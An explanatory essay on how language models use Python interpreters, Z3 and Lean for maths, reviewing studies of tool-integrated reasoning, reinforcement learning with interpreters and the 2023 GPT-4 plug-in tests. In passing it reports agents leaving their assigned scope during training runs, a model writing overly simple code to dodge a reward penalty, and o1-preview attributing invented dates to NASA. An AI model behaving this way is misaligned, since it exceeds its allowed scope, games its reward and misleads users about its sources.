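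Persistent variables also allow a new kind of mistake. Suppose the model puts the starting balances of the bank problem in one block and the loop in another, then runs the loop a second time without resetting the balances. The loop starts from the final balances of the first run, adds another year's interest and stops. It prints the correct year, 2052, but the wrong balances, $142,300.66 and $154,684.75. Python reports no error because the code ran as written.

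The host application usually limits how long this can go on. Li and colleagues allowed up to 15 tool calls per problem in their tests. During part of their training, the model received a note to continue without Python once it had reached the limit.

They also found that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, often used Python inefficiently. It would start a long calculation in text before turning to code, or redo in text a calculation Python had just done. The team trained its own models on examples with added remarks, such as a reminder that there was no need to doubt Python's arithmetic. It still wanted the models to check the code's logic, which makes sense because errors are far more likely to come from the code a model writes than from Python's arithmetic.

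Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared several models and found that the stronger ones more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. All of the models commonly split problems into parts. Training on examples of these habits improved two of the three models the team tried, which is some evidence that the habits themselves help, although stronger models may simply do more of everything useful.

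### Code that calls other tools

With ordinary tool calls, every result goes back through the model. To average the exchange rates for 50 dates, the model may have to write 50 requests and then copy 50 numbers into a calculation. Some host applications instead make their tools available as functions inside the interpreter, so the model can write one program that requests each rate in a loop and prints the average. The program can also pass one function's output directly to another, which Toolformer couldn't do.

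Wolfram Language programs can already include Wolfram|Alpha queries. If ChatGPT had used one in its map of beef production, anyone who reran the code would have got current data.

However, the model receives only what the program prints. In the cheetah example, Wolfram|Alpha's reply described 75 miles per hour as a maximum speed. If a program printed only the number, the model would not receive that qualification.

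The host application also has fewer chances to intervene. With ordinary tool calls, it might require the user to approve each email the model sends. But if the model writes a program that sends emails in a loop, approving the program could mean approving a thousand messages. To keep control of each one, the developer has to put the check inside the email function, so that it runs on every call.

### Solvers and proof checkers

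Running a Python program shows only what it produces from the inputs it was given, and its arithmetic is exact only for some types of number. Python stores decimals as binary approximations by default, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. This is harmless in the bank problem, where the accounts differ by thousands of dollars, but it can matter when a program tests whether two numbers are equal.

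A logic solver such as Z3, from Microsoft Research, works from conditions rather than a sequence of steps. Suppose Joe wants to know how much he'd have to deposit each year to stay ahead of Jim through 31 December 2052. With Python alone, the model would have to try different deposits or derive a formula. With Z3, it can write almost the same loop as before, with an unknown d in place of 500. The loop builds a formula for Joe's balance, and Z3 searches for a value of d that makes the balance larger than Jim's. In whole cents, the smallest such deposit is $520.86.

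If Z3 finds a value, anyone can check it by putting it into the conditions. If Z3 reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable, as they are for a deposit of $520.85, then no solution exists, provided Z3 has no bug. A Python search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that there is no solution, because it may have looked in the wrong range. But Z3 can return "unknown" or run out of time, especially when the formulas multiply unknowns together.

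A proof checker can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. The loop shows that Jim is ahead at the end of 2052, but not that he stays ahead for ever. In Lean, a model could state that claim like this:

`theorem jim_stays_ahead (n : ℕ) (h : 53 ≤ n) : 11000 * (1.05 : ℝ)^n - 10000 < 900 * (1.1 : ℝ)^n`

The proof goes year by year. Suppose Jim has more than Joe after Joe's January deposit, and also has more than $10,000. A year later, Jim has 1.1 times as much, which is 1.05 times his old balance plus another 5% of it. The first part is more than 1.05 times Joe's old balance, and the second is more than $500, the amount Joe adds. So Jim is still ahead, and the same argument applies to the next year. Since both conditions hold after the 53rd payment, they hold after every later one.

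Once the model has written this argument in Lean's formal language, a small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check, so users need to trust relatively little code. But Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a proof and gives only a warning, so a host application has to check for `sorry` too.

Model-written code can still be risky to run when it uses Z3 or Lean. Models often call Z3 from a Python script, which can do anything Python can. Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean file can contain commands that run while Lean checks it.

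These tools also don't check that the model has translated the problem correctly. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so 5/100 is 0 unless the code specifies another type of number. A model that wrote the interest rate this way could describe two accounts that pay no interest and prove that Jim never overtakes Joe. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid for those accounts.

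Sometimes the problem can be read in more than one way. Davis and Aaronson assumed that Joe opens his account with $1,000 and makes his first extra deposit a year later. But "every January 1" could include 1 January 2000. Then he starts with $1,500, and Jim doesn't overtake him until 31 December 2053. Python, Z3 and Lean would each confirm either date, depending on which reading the model used.

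## Why an interpreter extends what a model can solve, and how models learn to use it

An interpreter prevents arithmetic errors, though a careful model might avoid many of them by checking its work. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) also argue that a model with a Python interpreter can reach solutions that the same model can't reach working only in text.

### What training can and can't add

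The claim responds to a dispute about reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a problem several times and software checks each final answer against the known one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts. It can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that such training can make a model more reliable at producing some correct solutions it could already produce, while it loses others. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that trained models did better than their untrained versions with one attempt per problem, but worse with many.

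Lin and Xu borrow Wu and colleagues' definitions. Call everything from the question to the final answer a trajectory, y, including any code and its output. The support of a model p on a question x is the set of trajectories it could produce at all:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

Taken literally, this is nearly useless for comparing models. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so its support contains every possible text, including proofs that nobody has found yet. The more useful notion is the empirical support, which has a threshold ε:

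supp(p, ε) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

With ε at 1/1,000, these are roughly the trajectories that would turn up in a thousand attempts.

### The random-oracle proof

Lin and Xu claim that for some ε and some family of problems, giving a text-only model a tool adds trajectories to its empirical support and removes none.

To show that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle, an imaginary black box. For each new input it returns a random string of m bits, and it returns the same string whenever it gets that input again. The problem is to give the oracle's output for a certain input. A model that can call the oracle gets the string for certain. A text-only model has to guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. So if y* is a correct trajectory, p is the model with the tool and q is the model without it,

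q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

Suppose m is 20 and the model with the tool produces y* half the time. The text-only model then produces it about once in two million attempts. For any threshold between these two probabilities, such as ε = 1/100, y* is in the set for the model with the tool but not in the set for the text-only model.

This part of the proof is valid, but it concerns information that a model could not obtain by reasoning, however long it reasoned. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealised version of real hash functions such as SHA-256. But a real hash function is a published procedure that a model could in principle carry out without running code, just as it could calculate compound interest.

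The other half of the proof has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the tool takes nothing away because a model can choose never to use it, so it can still produce any text-only trajectory with nonzero probability. That covers the first definition, but the theorem uses the second. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability it gives to tool calls reduces the probability of its text-only answers. Suppose a text-only model gives a certain answer 60% of the time, and the same model with a tool calls Python in half of those cases. It then gives the original answer only 30% of the time. With ε at 50%, adding the tool has removed that answer from the set.

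The theorem can be repaired if it counts only correct trajectories. In the oracle problem, every correct text-only answer depends on a lucky guess, so with a long enough output none of them reaches ε. The text-only set is then empty, and an empty set is contained in any other. But this repair works only for a problem designed to be impossible without the tool, and it doesn't show that a model keeps its old abilities when it gets an interpreter. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) nonetheless treats the matter as settled when it says that Lin and Xu proved that tools break "inherent capability ceilings".

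### A loop costs less than its narration

Lin and Xu's second argument, which is more relevant to real problems than their first, is about the length of solutions. Suppose a model has to check every whole number up to N. In Python, this takes a two-line loop of a few dozen tokens, whether N is ten or ten million. In text, the model has to write out each check, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to N. At ten tokens per check, a model reaches a limit of 16,384 tokens after about 1,600 numbers. Similarly, solving n linear equations in n unknowns takes one line of Python, while the text needed to write out every step of the standard method grows with n³.

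To make this precise, they group trajectories that use the same algorithm and call each group a strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one trajectory in the group that uses no more than B tokens, counting the question, the model's text and the tool's input and output. For any budget, there is a problem size at which code that loops through the steps still fits, but writing out each step in text does not.

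This argument seems right, with two qualifications. The budget covers tokens, not computing time, so a three-line program that would run for a century counts as feasible. The argument is also about individual strategies, while users care about problems, which can often be solved in more than one way. Solving the bank problem year by year takes 158 operations, but a model that derives the formula for Joe's balance can go almost straight to the 52nd and 53rd payments.

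One of Lin and Xu's own examples shows the difference. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of another length b, and fits in a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, is this possible? Their model set x = a/(a + b) and reduced the question to whether

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

has a solution with x between 0 and 1, other than ½. It then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs, which printed 940. Narrating 10,000 numerical searches would be hopeless. But the left side is a convex function of x that runs from nπ/6 to mπ/6, and with a little more work it follows that a solution exists exactly when one of the numbers is at most 5 and the other at least 7. That makes 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. The program let the model skip an insight, which is valuable, but the problem was never out of reach for text.

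A model working in text can also fail well within the budget. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that require a sequence of moves to turn one arrangement of items into another. A conventional search program solves them in under a tenth of a second. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles when the shortest solution took 10 moves, 34% at 30 moves and under 10% beyond 50. Across the models, accuracy was 17–42% in text and 76–94% with tools.

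The chance of a slip seems to grow as the model goes on. With the values Guo and colleagues use for GPT-4o, it is about 0.02 + 0.001·i at step i, so the chance of getting through m steps without an error is at most about

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005·m(m + 1))

This formula gives 78% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, whereas a constant 2% error rate per step would give 55% for 30. The close match isn't independent evidence, because they fitted the formula to the same accuracy curve. Their explanation, that the model's attention spreads out as the text gets longer, is less certain than the measurements, because the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. Wu discloses ties to two AI companies that might benefit from tool-using systems, though neither funded the work. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones can probably complete more steps before making errors.

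### The experiment with Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model. They trained it with reinforcement learning and a Python interpreter on 10,000 maths problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With k at 256, this is a rough measure of what a model can solve at all.

The tests were two years of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection whose answers software can check reliably.

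| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On AIME, the gaps at 256 attempts are two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is more convincing. The model with Python solved about 79 of the 512 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and the reverse happened on about 9 (1.8%). Some of these differences are probably luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts could easily miss it in another 256, but luck alone wouldn't produce such a lopsided result.

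The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model on the same 10,000 problems, but they don't seem to have used it here. Their pass@k results label the text-only model simply as Qwen3 8B, and the model with the interpreter as trained with reinforcement learning. If only the second model had that training, the table mixes the effect of the interpreter with the effect of the training. The gap at one attempt is more doubtful, because training usually helps there. At 256 attempts, training a text-only model tends to do little good or even some harm, so the missing training probably doesn't explain that gap.

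In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the interpreter from the effect of training. They compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with and without training, each working both in text and with code. With many attempts per problem, the best of the four was the untrained model told to use Python if needed. So the interpreter widens the range of problems the model can solve, and training mostly helps it succeed in fewer attempts. Lin and Xu concluded that training with tools avoids the usual trade-off between range and success in fewer attempts, but they didn't test an untrained model with an interpreter, which would have revealed the trade-off.

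The same experiment bears on the gap in the proof, because the trained model's scores dropped a lot when Bai and colleagues took the interpreter away. The model had not simply added a tool to its old abilities. But this isn't inevitable. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a training method that raised two models' average scores by 14.0% and 14.8% and kept or improved their text-only results on most benchmarks.

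Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only with problems that are mostly computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (computation can't solve it) to 5 (a textbook application of an algorithm). The gains were largest on the highest-rated problems, but even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead at 256 attempts.

One reason is that a model can use code to test a guess. In another of Lin and Xu's examples, the model had to find the largest number λ that satisfies a condition on the roots of two cubic polynomials. It guessed √3 from a simple case, used Python to compute the roots in a few other cases, and then returned to algebra for a general argument. The computed roots gave the model some reason to think the guess was worth proving, though Python couldn't have proved it.

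The ratings come from a single model, so the 9 points are only a rough estimate. Bai and colleagues sorted problems by subject instead and found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, where the code is useless if the model misunderstands the figure.

### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

Training a model to use an interpreter works much like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the model runs real programs during each attempt, as in the code interpreter session with Joe's spreadsheet. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and nothing for the code itself. The training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, including choices about when to write code.

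The interpreter's output is part of the trajectory, but the model didn't write it, so the training software masks it. The model can still read masked output but isn't trained to produce it. Without the mask, the model would partly learn to predict what Python prints, when the interpreter is there so that it doesn't have to. Li and colleagues, who taught models not to doubt Python's arithmetic, found that masking also made training much less likely to collapse.

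Feng and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on worked examples. They made these by replacing the hand calculations in written solutions with code and its output, then keeping the solutions that still reached the right answer. This training raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. A text-only version, trained on its own worked examples, reached 40.0% after more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This comparison is fairer than the one in Lin and Xu's table because both models had both stages of training. By the end, the model with the interpreter used code on nearly 98% of problems, and its average answer had shrunk from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

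Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, skipped the worked examples and applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points more than the same training produced without a tool. That score represents 13 of 30 problems on a single attempt, whereas Feng and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts. *ToRL* miscalculates the model's average on five benchmarks as 62.1%. The five scores it lists average 56.1%, so the lead over an older tool-using model is 8.6 points, not the claimed 14.7.

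Running code slows training. Each training step took 118 seconds with no tool calls, 237 with one call allowed per answer, and 288 with two. Allowing the second call raised accuracy by about 2 points.

Li, Zou and Liu also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when an answer contained code that didn't run. This didn't help, and they suspect the model started writing overly simple code to avoid errors. Results from Bai and colleagues suggest another reason. In their tests, 39.4% of correct answers included code that failed, and all the code ran in 36.0% of wrong answers. The model often fixes something after an error message, but it gets no such prompt when the wrong program runs cleanly. Li and colleagues used a milder penalty, which applied only if every piece of code in an answer failed.

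During this training, nobody checks the model's code before it runs. Lin and Xu's set-up generates 768 answers at every step, far too many for anyone to read. Li, Zou and Liu first tried a fast Python tool that wasn't isolated from the training system, then switched to a slower, isolated sandbox because a crash in the model's code could have ruined the whole run. They switched for stability, but isolation also matters for security, because some agents left their assigned scope during training runs in 2026.

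### A bonus for early code

Lin and Xu noticed that their model often did most of its reasoning in text and called Python only at the end. To get it to experiment with code sooner, they added a small bonus to the reward for correct answers that used code early, but training soon collapsed.

The cause was the way the training algorithm compares answers. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each an advantage:

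Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the answer's reward, and std is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has four answers, all correct, and they first use code after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without the bonus, all four have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a small bonus, the rewards might be 1.13, 1.04, 0.96 and 0.87. Subtracting the mean removes the 1 that each answer earned for being correct, and dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. The advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3.

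So the training discourages two correct answers, one of them strongly, just because they used code later than the others. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantages stay the same.

Lin and Xu's solution is to compute the advantage from correctness alone and adjust it afterwards. They call this advantage shaping. For each correct answer that contains code,

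Aᵢ = Cᵢ + clip(δ · (pᵢ − mean(p)) / mean(L), −k·Cᵢ, k·Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is the advantage from correctness, pᵢ is the position where code first appears, and L is the set of answer lengths. δ is negative, so early code raises the advantage. The clip function keeps the adjustment between −k·Cᵢ and k·Cᵢ. Lin and Xu set k to 0.7 or 0.9, so a correct answer's advantage stays positive and keeps at least 30% or 10% of its original value, respectively. In the group above, every Cᵢ is zero, so the adjustment is also zero.

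If half of the answers in a group are wrong, each correct one has a Cᵢ of 1. With the same four positions, an average length of 8,000 tokens and δ = −2, the earliest answer's advantage rises to 1.375 and the latest one's falls to 0.625. Both advantages are positive, so the training still encourages both answers.

Training stayed stable with this method, and the model used code earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, it first used code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu read many answers and found no pointless code inserted to earn the bonus.

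But accuracy didn't change. Lin and Xu had hoped that early code would open up new ways of solving problems, but on this evidence it mostly led to more code. Rewarding early code may also be unnecessary, since Feng and colleagues' model learned during training to use code earlier without any bonus.

### Checking and backtracking

More recently, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared what stronger and weaker models do between runs of code. They used a language model to count habits such as verification and backtracking in the answers of three others. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, verified something in at least 96% of its answers and backtracked from a failed attempt in 44%. The two weaker models backtracked in 9% and 7%.

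The team trained three models in such habits, using examples that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten, along with Feng and colleagues' method. Two of the models improved, one of them from 44.7% to 49.5% in average accuracy on three maths benchmarks. The third, Qwen3-8B, fell from 74.0% to 65.6%, even though it showed the intended habits. The rewritten examples may have displaced something that already worked. Qwen3-8B's answers became much shorter after the first stage of training, and by the end it used words like "wait" and "check" less often than after the standard training. The base version of Qwen3-8B benefited from the new examples, at least in the first stage.

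A check is also useful only if it can expose a mistake. Rerunning the loop in the bank problem will always give 2052, but comparing that result with the formula's could reveal an error in either. Qwen3-8B got 66.5% of the problems right on the benchmark where the team counted its habits. If it verified something in 96% of its answers there, at least 88% of its wrong answers included a check that didn't correct them.

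## Measured gains, and errors between model and engine

Researchers trained most of the models in those experiments specially to use an interpreter. Davis and Aaronson instead tested GPT-4 with a plug-in switched on, as an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber could use it in the summer of 2023. Their scores are now out of date, but their records of what passed between GPT-4 and the engines are still useful because they show how a correct engine can contribute to a wrong answer.

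### The plug-in test of 2023

The bank problem is one of 105 problems that Davis and Aaronson wrote before either had used the plug-ins. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson calls the project an "adversarial collaboration". He was on leave to work at OpenAI and excited about language models, while Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims.

Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, which mostly need elementary science and a lot of tedious work, such as finding the mass of chlorine in a triangular prism at the freezing point of mercury. He also wrote 53 "calculation-free" problems that a person with a map or an encyclopedia could answer in their head. One is whether Joe and Beth could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. They could, but GPT-4 answered no with either plug-in. Aaronson wrote 20 "motivated numerical" problems that people might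 actually wonder about, such as how big a black hole the Earth would make.

| Problem set | Problems | Score with Wolfram plug-in | Score with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 on the calculation-free set, so the scores of 30.7 and 34.2 are only about 8 and 12 points above chance. Twelve of these questions asked whether three cities ran clockwise or counterclockwise on a map. GPT-4 queried Wolfram|Alpha about every one and got fewer than the six right answers expected from guessing. With Code Interpreter, it got nine right without running any code, though luck could explain both results.

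Davis and Aaronson warn that their test sets were too small and haphazard to support statistically valid conclusions, and that the scores are meaningless in themselves. They are confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 significantly stronger, but they tried only a few of the problems on GPT-4 alone, so the test doesn't measure how much the engine added.

Marking by hand is also error-prone. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Davis tested GPT-4 on a reader's question about the variance of a random variable that follows an exponential distribution with rate 1 a third of the time and rate 2 otherwise. He marked its answer with Wolfram|Alpha, 1/18, as right and its answer with Code Interpreter, 5/9, as wrong. The correct variance is 5/9, because the mean of the squares is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1 and the square of the mean is 4/9. Davis also reported that the Python call was completely wrong, so GPT-4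 may have reached the correct answer by luck. This question wasn't one of the 105, but the marking error is a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two points.

### How the exchanges failed

Some interface failures occurred when GPT-4 queried Wolfram|Alpha. In one problem, GPT-4 had to sort a list of historical events by starting date. It called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, got nothing it could use, and gave up on the whole problem. GPT-4 knows this date without a plug-in, so using the engine made its result worse.

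Other errors happened when GPT-4 processed Wolfram|Alpha's output. Aaronson asked for the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Wolfram|Alpha returned an exact fraction whose numerator and denominator each had more than 1,500 digits. The value is about 0.289, but GPT-4 couldn't estimate it and didn't query Wolfram|Alpha for a decimal. The results table still lists full marks for this answer.

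In a problem about twin stars, GPT-4 needed the distance between the stars in astronomical units. Wolfram|Alpha returned the correct distance in metres. GPT-4 only had to divide by about 150 billion to convert it, but failed despite making eight calls.

GPT-4 could also reject a correct result. One of Davis's problems is to find the average wavelength of photons whose energies follow a bell curve around 2 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A photon's wavelength is hc/E, where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and E is the energy, so it grows without limit as E approaches zero. The probability density at zero energy is only about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁴, but because it isn't zero, the average is infinite.

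GPT-4 set up the integral correctly and sent it to Wolfram|Alpha, which found that it didn't converge. GPT-4 apologised for a mistake it hadn't made and tried again, but kept getting the same result. An infinite answer to a physics question usually means that somebody has made a mistake, but according to the problem statement, the answer to this one wasn't physically plausible.

GPT-4 made some pointless calls. It once sent Wolfram|Alpha the formula `F = m*a` and asked for F, and Wolfram|Alpha returned `a m`. GPT-4 also wrote a Python program that printed two numbers already in its code, the total weights of gold and uranium ever mined.

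GPT-4 also did some calculations itself instead of sending them to an engine. It sorted every list in the sorting problems this way, sometimes wrongly, though sorting is one of the easiest things to do in Python. It made a mistake rearranging a formula that either engine could have rearranged correctly. It also worked through the bank problem in text, even though Code Interpreter was available.

Davis and Aaronson's tables suggest that a perfect connection between GPT-4 and Wolfram|Alpha would have raised the score on the 32 arbitrary numerical problems only from 8.25 to 9. The gain would have come from three problems, including the photons and the twin stars, on which GPT-4 had roughly the right method but couldn't complete the solution, and scored 0.75 each. GPT-4 scored zero on 23 others. Davis and Aaronson attribute 16 of these to a misunderstood problem or a wrong analysis, and none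 explicitly to a failed exchange with the engine. They still concluded that fixing failures between model and engine was a central challenge, and Aaronson thought better interfaces could bring enormous gains.

In the other two sets, failed exchanges seem to account for about four zeros. Altogether that is under a tenth of the points GPT-4 lost with Wolfram|Alpha. The count is rough, because Davis and Aaronson's labels are broad and some wrong analyses might have gone better with a more helpful engine.

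In *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, Marcus and Davis separate two problems. GPT-4 couldn't reliably turn a word problem into mathematics, and it couldn't reliably use its tools. The count suggests that the first problem mattered far more. It is also harder to fix from outside, since Wolfram Research could improve its error messages but not GPT-4's understanding of a physical setup such as a pendulum.

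Running a problem several times and taking the most common answer can correct occasional errors. Davis and Aaronson's project page lists a study by Kumar and Kats, who tested GPT-4 with Code Interpreter on 13 introductory problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism. They ran each problem ten times, and the most common answer was right for all 13. This wouldn't help if GPT-4 misread a problem the same way every time.

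### SciBench

A larger study from the same summer did compare models with and without an engine. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *SciBench*, collected 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They gave each model a few worked examples, either in text alone or with Python code added, and counted numerical answers within 5% as correct. These are the average scores on the textbook problems:

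| Model | Worked examples in text | Worked examples with Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.36% | 43.22% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.99% | 19.91% |
| Claude 2 | 15.26% | 14.92% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17% | 5.32% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.60% | 1.20% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.40% | 5.14% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.45% | 28.47% |

Python helped two of the seven models. GPT-4-Turbo's fall is surprising because it was newer than GPT-4 and better in text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model might have become worse at understanding programs.

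The models did worse with Wolfram Language. Claude 2 scored 6.70 points lower with it than in text, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 6.17 points lower, falling from 8.40% to 2.23%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models made syntax errors when they translated their solutions. That seems likely, since models have much more published Python than Wolfram Language to learn from.

Davis and Aaronson knew of this result and reported the opposite, that the Wolfram plug-in certainly improved on plain GPT-4. But they had hardly tested plain GPT-4, and the two studies used different systems. Wang and colleagues tested Wolfram Language with GPT-3.5, Claude and the LLaMA models, but not GPT-4, and wrote their own prompts. Davis and Aaronson used the official plug-in, which came with long instructions from Wolfram Research and let GPT-4 try again after an error message. Both results could easily be right,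 since access to an engine may help a strong model with a good connection and hurt a weak model with a poor one.

One problem in *SciBench* shows that using a program for arithmetic can introduce other errors. The task is to compare how much blue and red light a black body gives off at 298 K. In text, GPT-4 wrote the right formula but miscalculated. When it also had to write a Python program, it put one wavelength in the wrong place in the formula and got 3.95 × 10³³ instead of the correct ratio, 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶.

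Wang and colleagues also used a language model to sort GPT-3.5's errors by cause, and people checked the results. With external tools, the share of errors due to calculation fell from 14.5% to 6.2%, but GPT-3.5 had more trouble translating its solutions into correct programs.

GPT-4 with Python had the best score in the table, 43.22%. GPT-4-Turbo, a slightly newer model, scored almost as high, 42.37%, when Wang and colleagues gave it no tools or examples and just told it to work step by step.

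### The retest without Wolfram|Alpha

In September 2024, Davis gave the 105 problems to o1-preview, which had neither of the 2023 plug-ins. It got 90 right, compared with about 53 for GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha and 58 with Code Interpreter. It solved 24 of the 32 arbitrary numerical problems, 48 of the 53 calculation-free ones and 18 of Aaronson's 20.

The scoring was a little generous. Davis counted two flawed answers as right: one to a pendulum problem, where o1-preview had the weight moving down instead of up, and one to the bank problem, which had an off-by-one error. Without those two, the first score would be 22. He also tried only three of the 12 clockwise questions, and assumed o1-preview would get the others right because it had found a method that worked, applying an area formula to the cities' latitudes and longitudes. The problems and answers had been online for a year, so o1-preview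 could have seen them in training, though Davis doubted that this made much difference. None of these comes close to explaining a gap of more than 30 problems.

Would an engine have helped o1-preview with the 15 it got wrong? Probably with three of them:

- It had to count the total lunar eclipses between Jules Verne's death and the first moon landing. It listed dates that it claimed came from a NASA web page, but they bore no relation to NASA's dates.
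- It lost a factor of π² partway through a long sum.
- It gave a finite average wavelength for the photons, though Wolfram|Alpha had returned the right result in 2023.

Most of the other errors were failures to picture a scene. Four were on questions about an astronaut on the far side of the Moon during an eclipse. The Earth is never visible from there, but o1-preview gave the same answers as for the near side. An engine can't correct that kind of mistake unless the model first describes the scene correctly.

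### Do models need an engine?

In 2023, Stephen Wolfram argued that without an engine, developers would have to fix a language model's errors one at a time, almost endlessly. The retest is evidence against this, because OpenAI fixed a great many at once by training a model to reason at greater length. It is also evidence against Marcus and Davis's more pessimistic expectation that fundamental problems would keep limiting how well AI could apply mathematics to real situations. They allowed that major innovation might solve these problems, and training models to reason may be such an innovation.

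But most of the 105 problems need only a few operations. They don't include the 75-digit additions or long searches that models working in text still failed in later tests. The retest also compares a new model without an engine to an old model with one. Researchers have to give the same model the same problems with and without an engine to find out what the engine adds.

Recent comparisons of this kind mostly favour the engine. In the SageMath tests, access to the engine removed about 23% of GPT-5.5's errors. Python had removed about 18% of GPT-4's errors in *SciBench*. The two tests used different problems, so the figures don't show a trend, but they suggest that engines are still useful even though models have improved. The gains were much larger on puzzles that need long sequences of moves, as in Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiments.

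In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compared models with and without Code Interpreter on 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems. They chose problems that Python helps with but is not enough to solve. The interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points.

The evidence best supports a weaker version of Wolfram's claim. A strong model can answer many technical questions without an engine, including most of those Davis and Aaronson wrote, but it usually does better with an engine, especially on long calculations. The comparisons with SageMath and Python support using computational engines in general, but not choosing Wolfram|Alpha over a free Python interpreter. In 2023, neither plug-in was clearly better.

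### Better answers, worse explanations

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also compared the reasoning behind the answers head to head, and models without the interpreter won up to 41.5% more often. The team describes this as tool-induced myopia, where a model runs correct code, gets a correct number, and presents the number as if it were an argument.

A model asked for the largest value of an expression over all positive integers could test the first million, find that the largest value among them is 12, and answer 12 without proving that no later value is larger. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not discourage this.

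This may not matter to an engineer who wants a number, provided the number is right. A student who wants to understand the solution is worse off, as is anyone who has to check the answer, because they have less reasoning to follow.

Some of the team's other findings are harder to interpret. The more often a model called the interpreter, the less coherent its reasoning was. That could be an effect of the tool, but models may also call it more often on hard problems, where they would reason badly anyway. The team also found that errors shifted from arithmetic towards logic, assumptions and creativity. Some shift is inevitable. If a model makes 10 arithmetic errors and 20 logical ones, and Python prevents all the arithmetic errors, logical errors go from two-thirds of the total to all of it, even if the model's logic is no worse. The head-to-head comparisons don't have this problem, so they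 are better evidence.

### Tools that nobody needed

Other systems have also made pointless tool calls, as GPT-4 did in 2023. *SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as relying on external tools for questions the model could have answered correctly from its own knowledge. In one test, the researchers gave two agent systems 50 grade-school word problems that didn't require tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. Both still used tools, and took about ten times as long as GPT alone. In a separate comparison, models with tools sometimes gave wrong answers to questions they could have got right without them.

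Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the question. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models still called a tool in an average of 19.8% of cases, and openly available models did so in 37.5%. If the tool is an interpreter, each of these calls runs a program unnecessarily.

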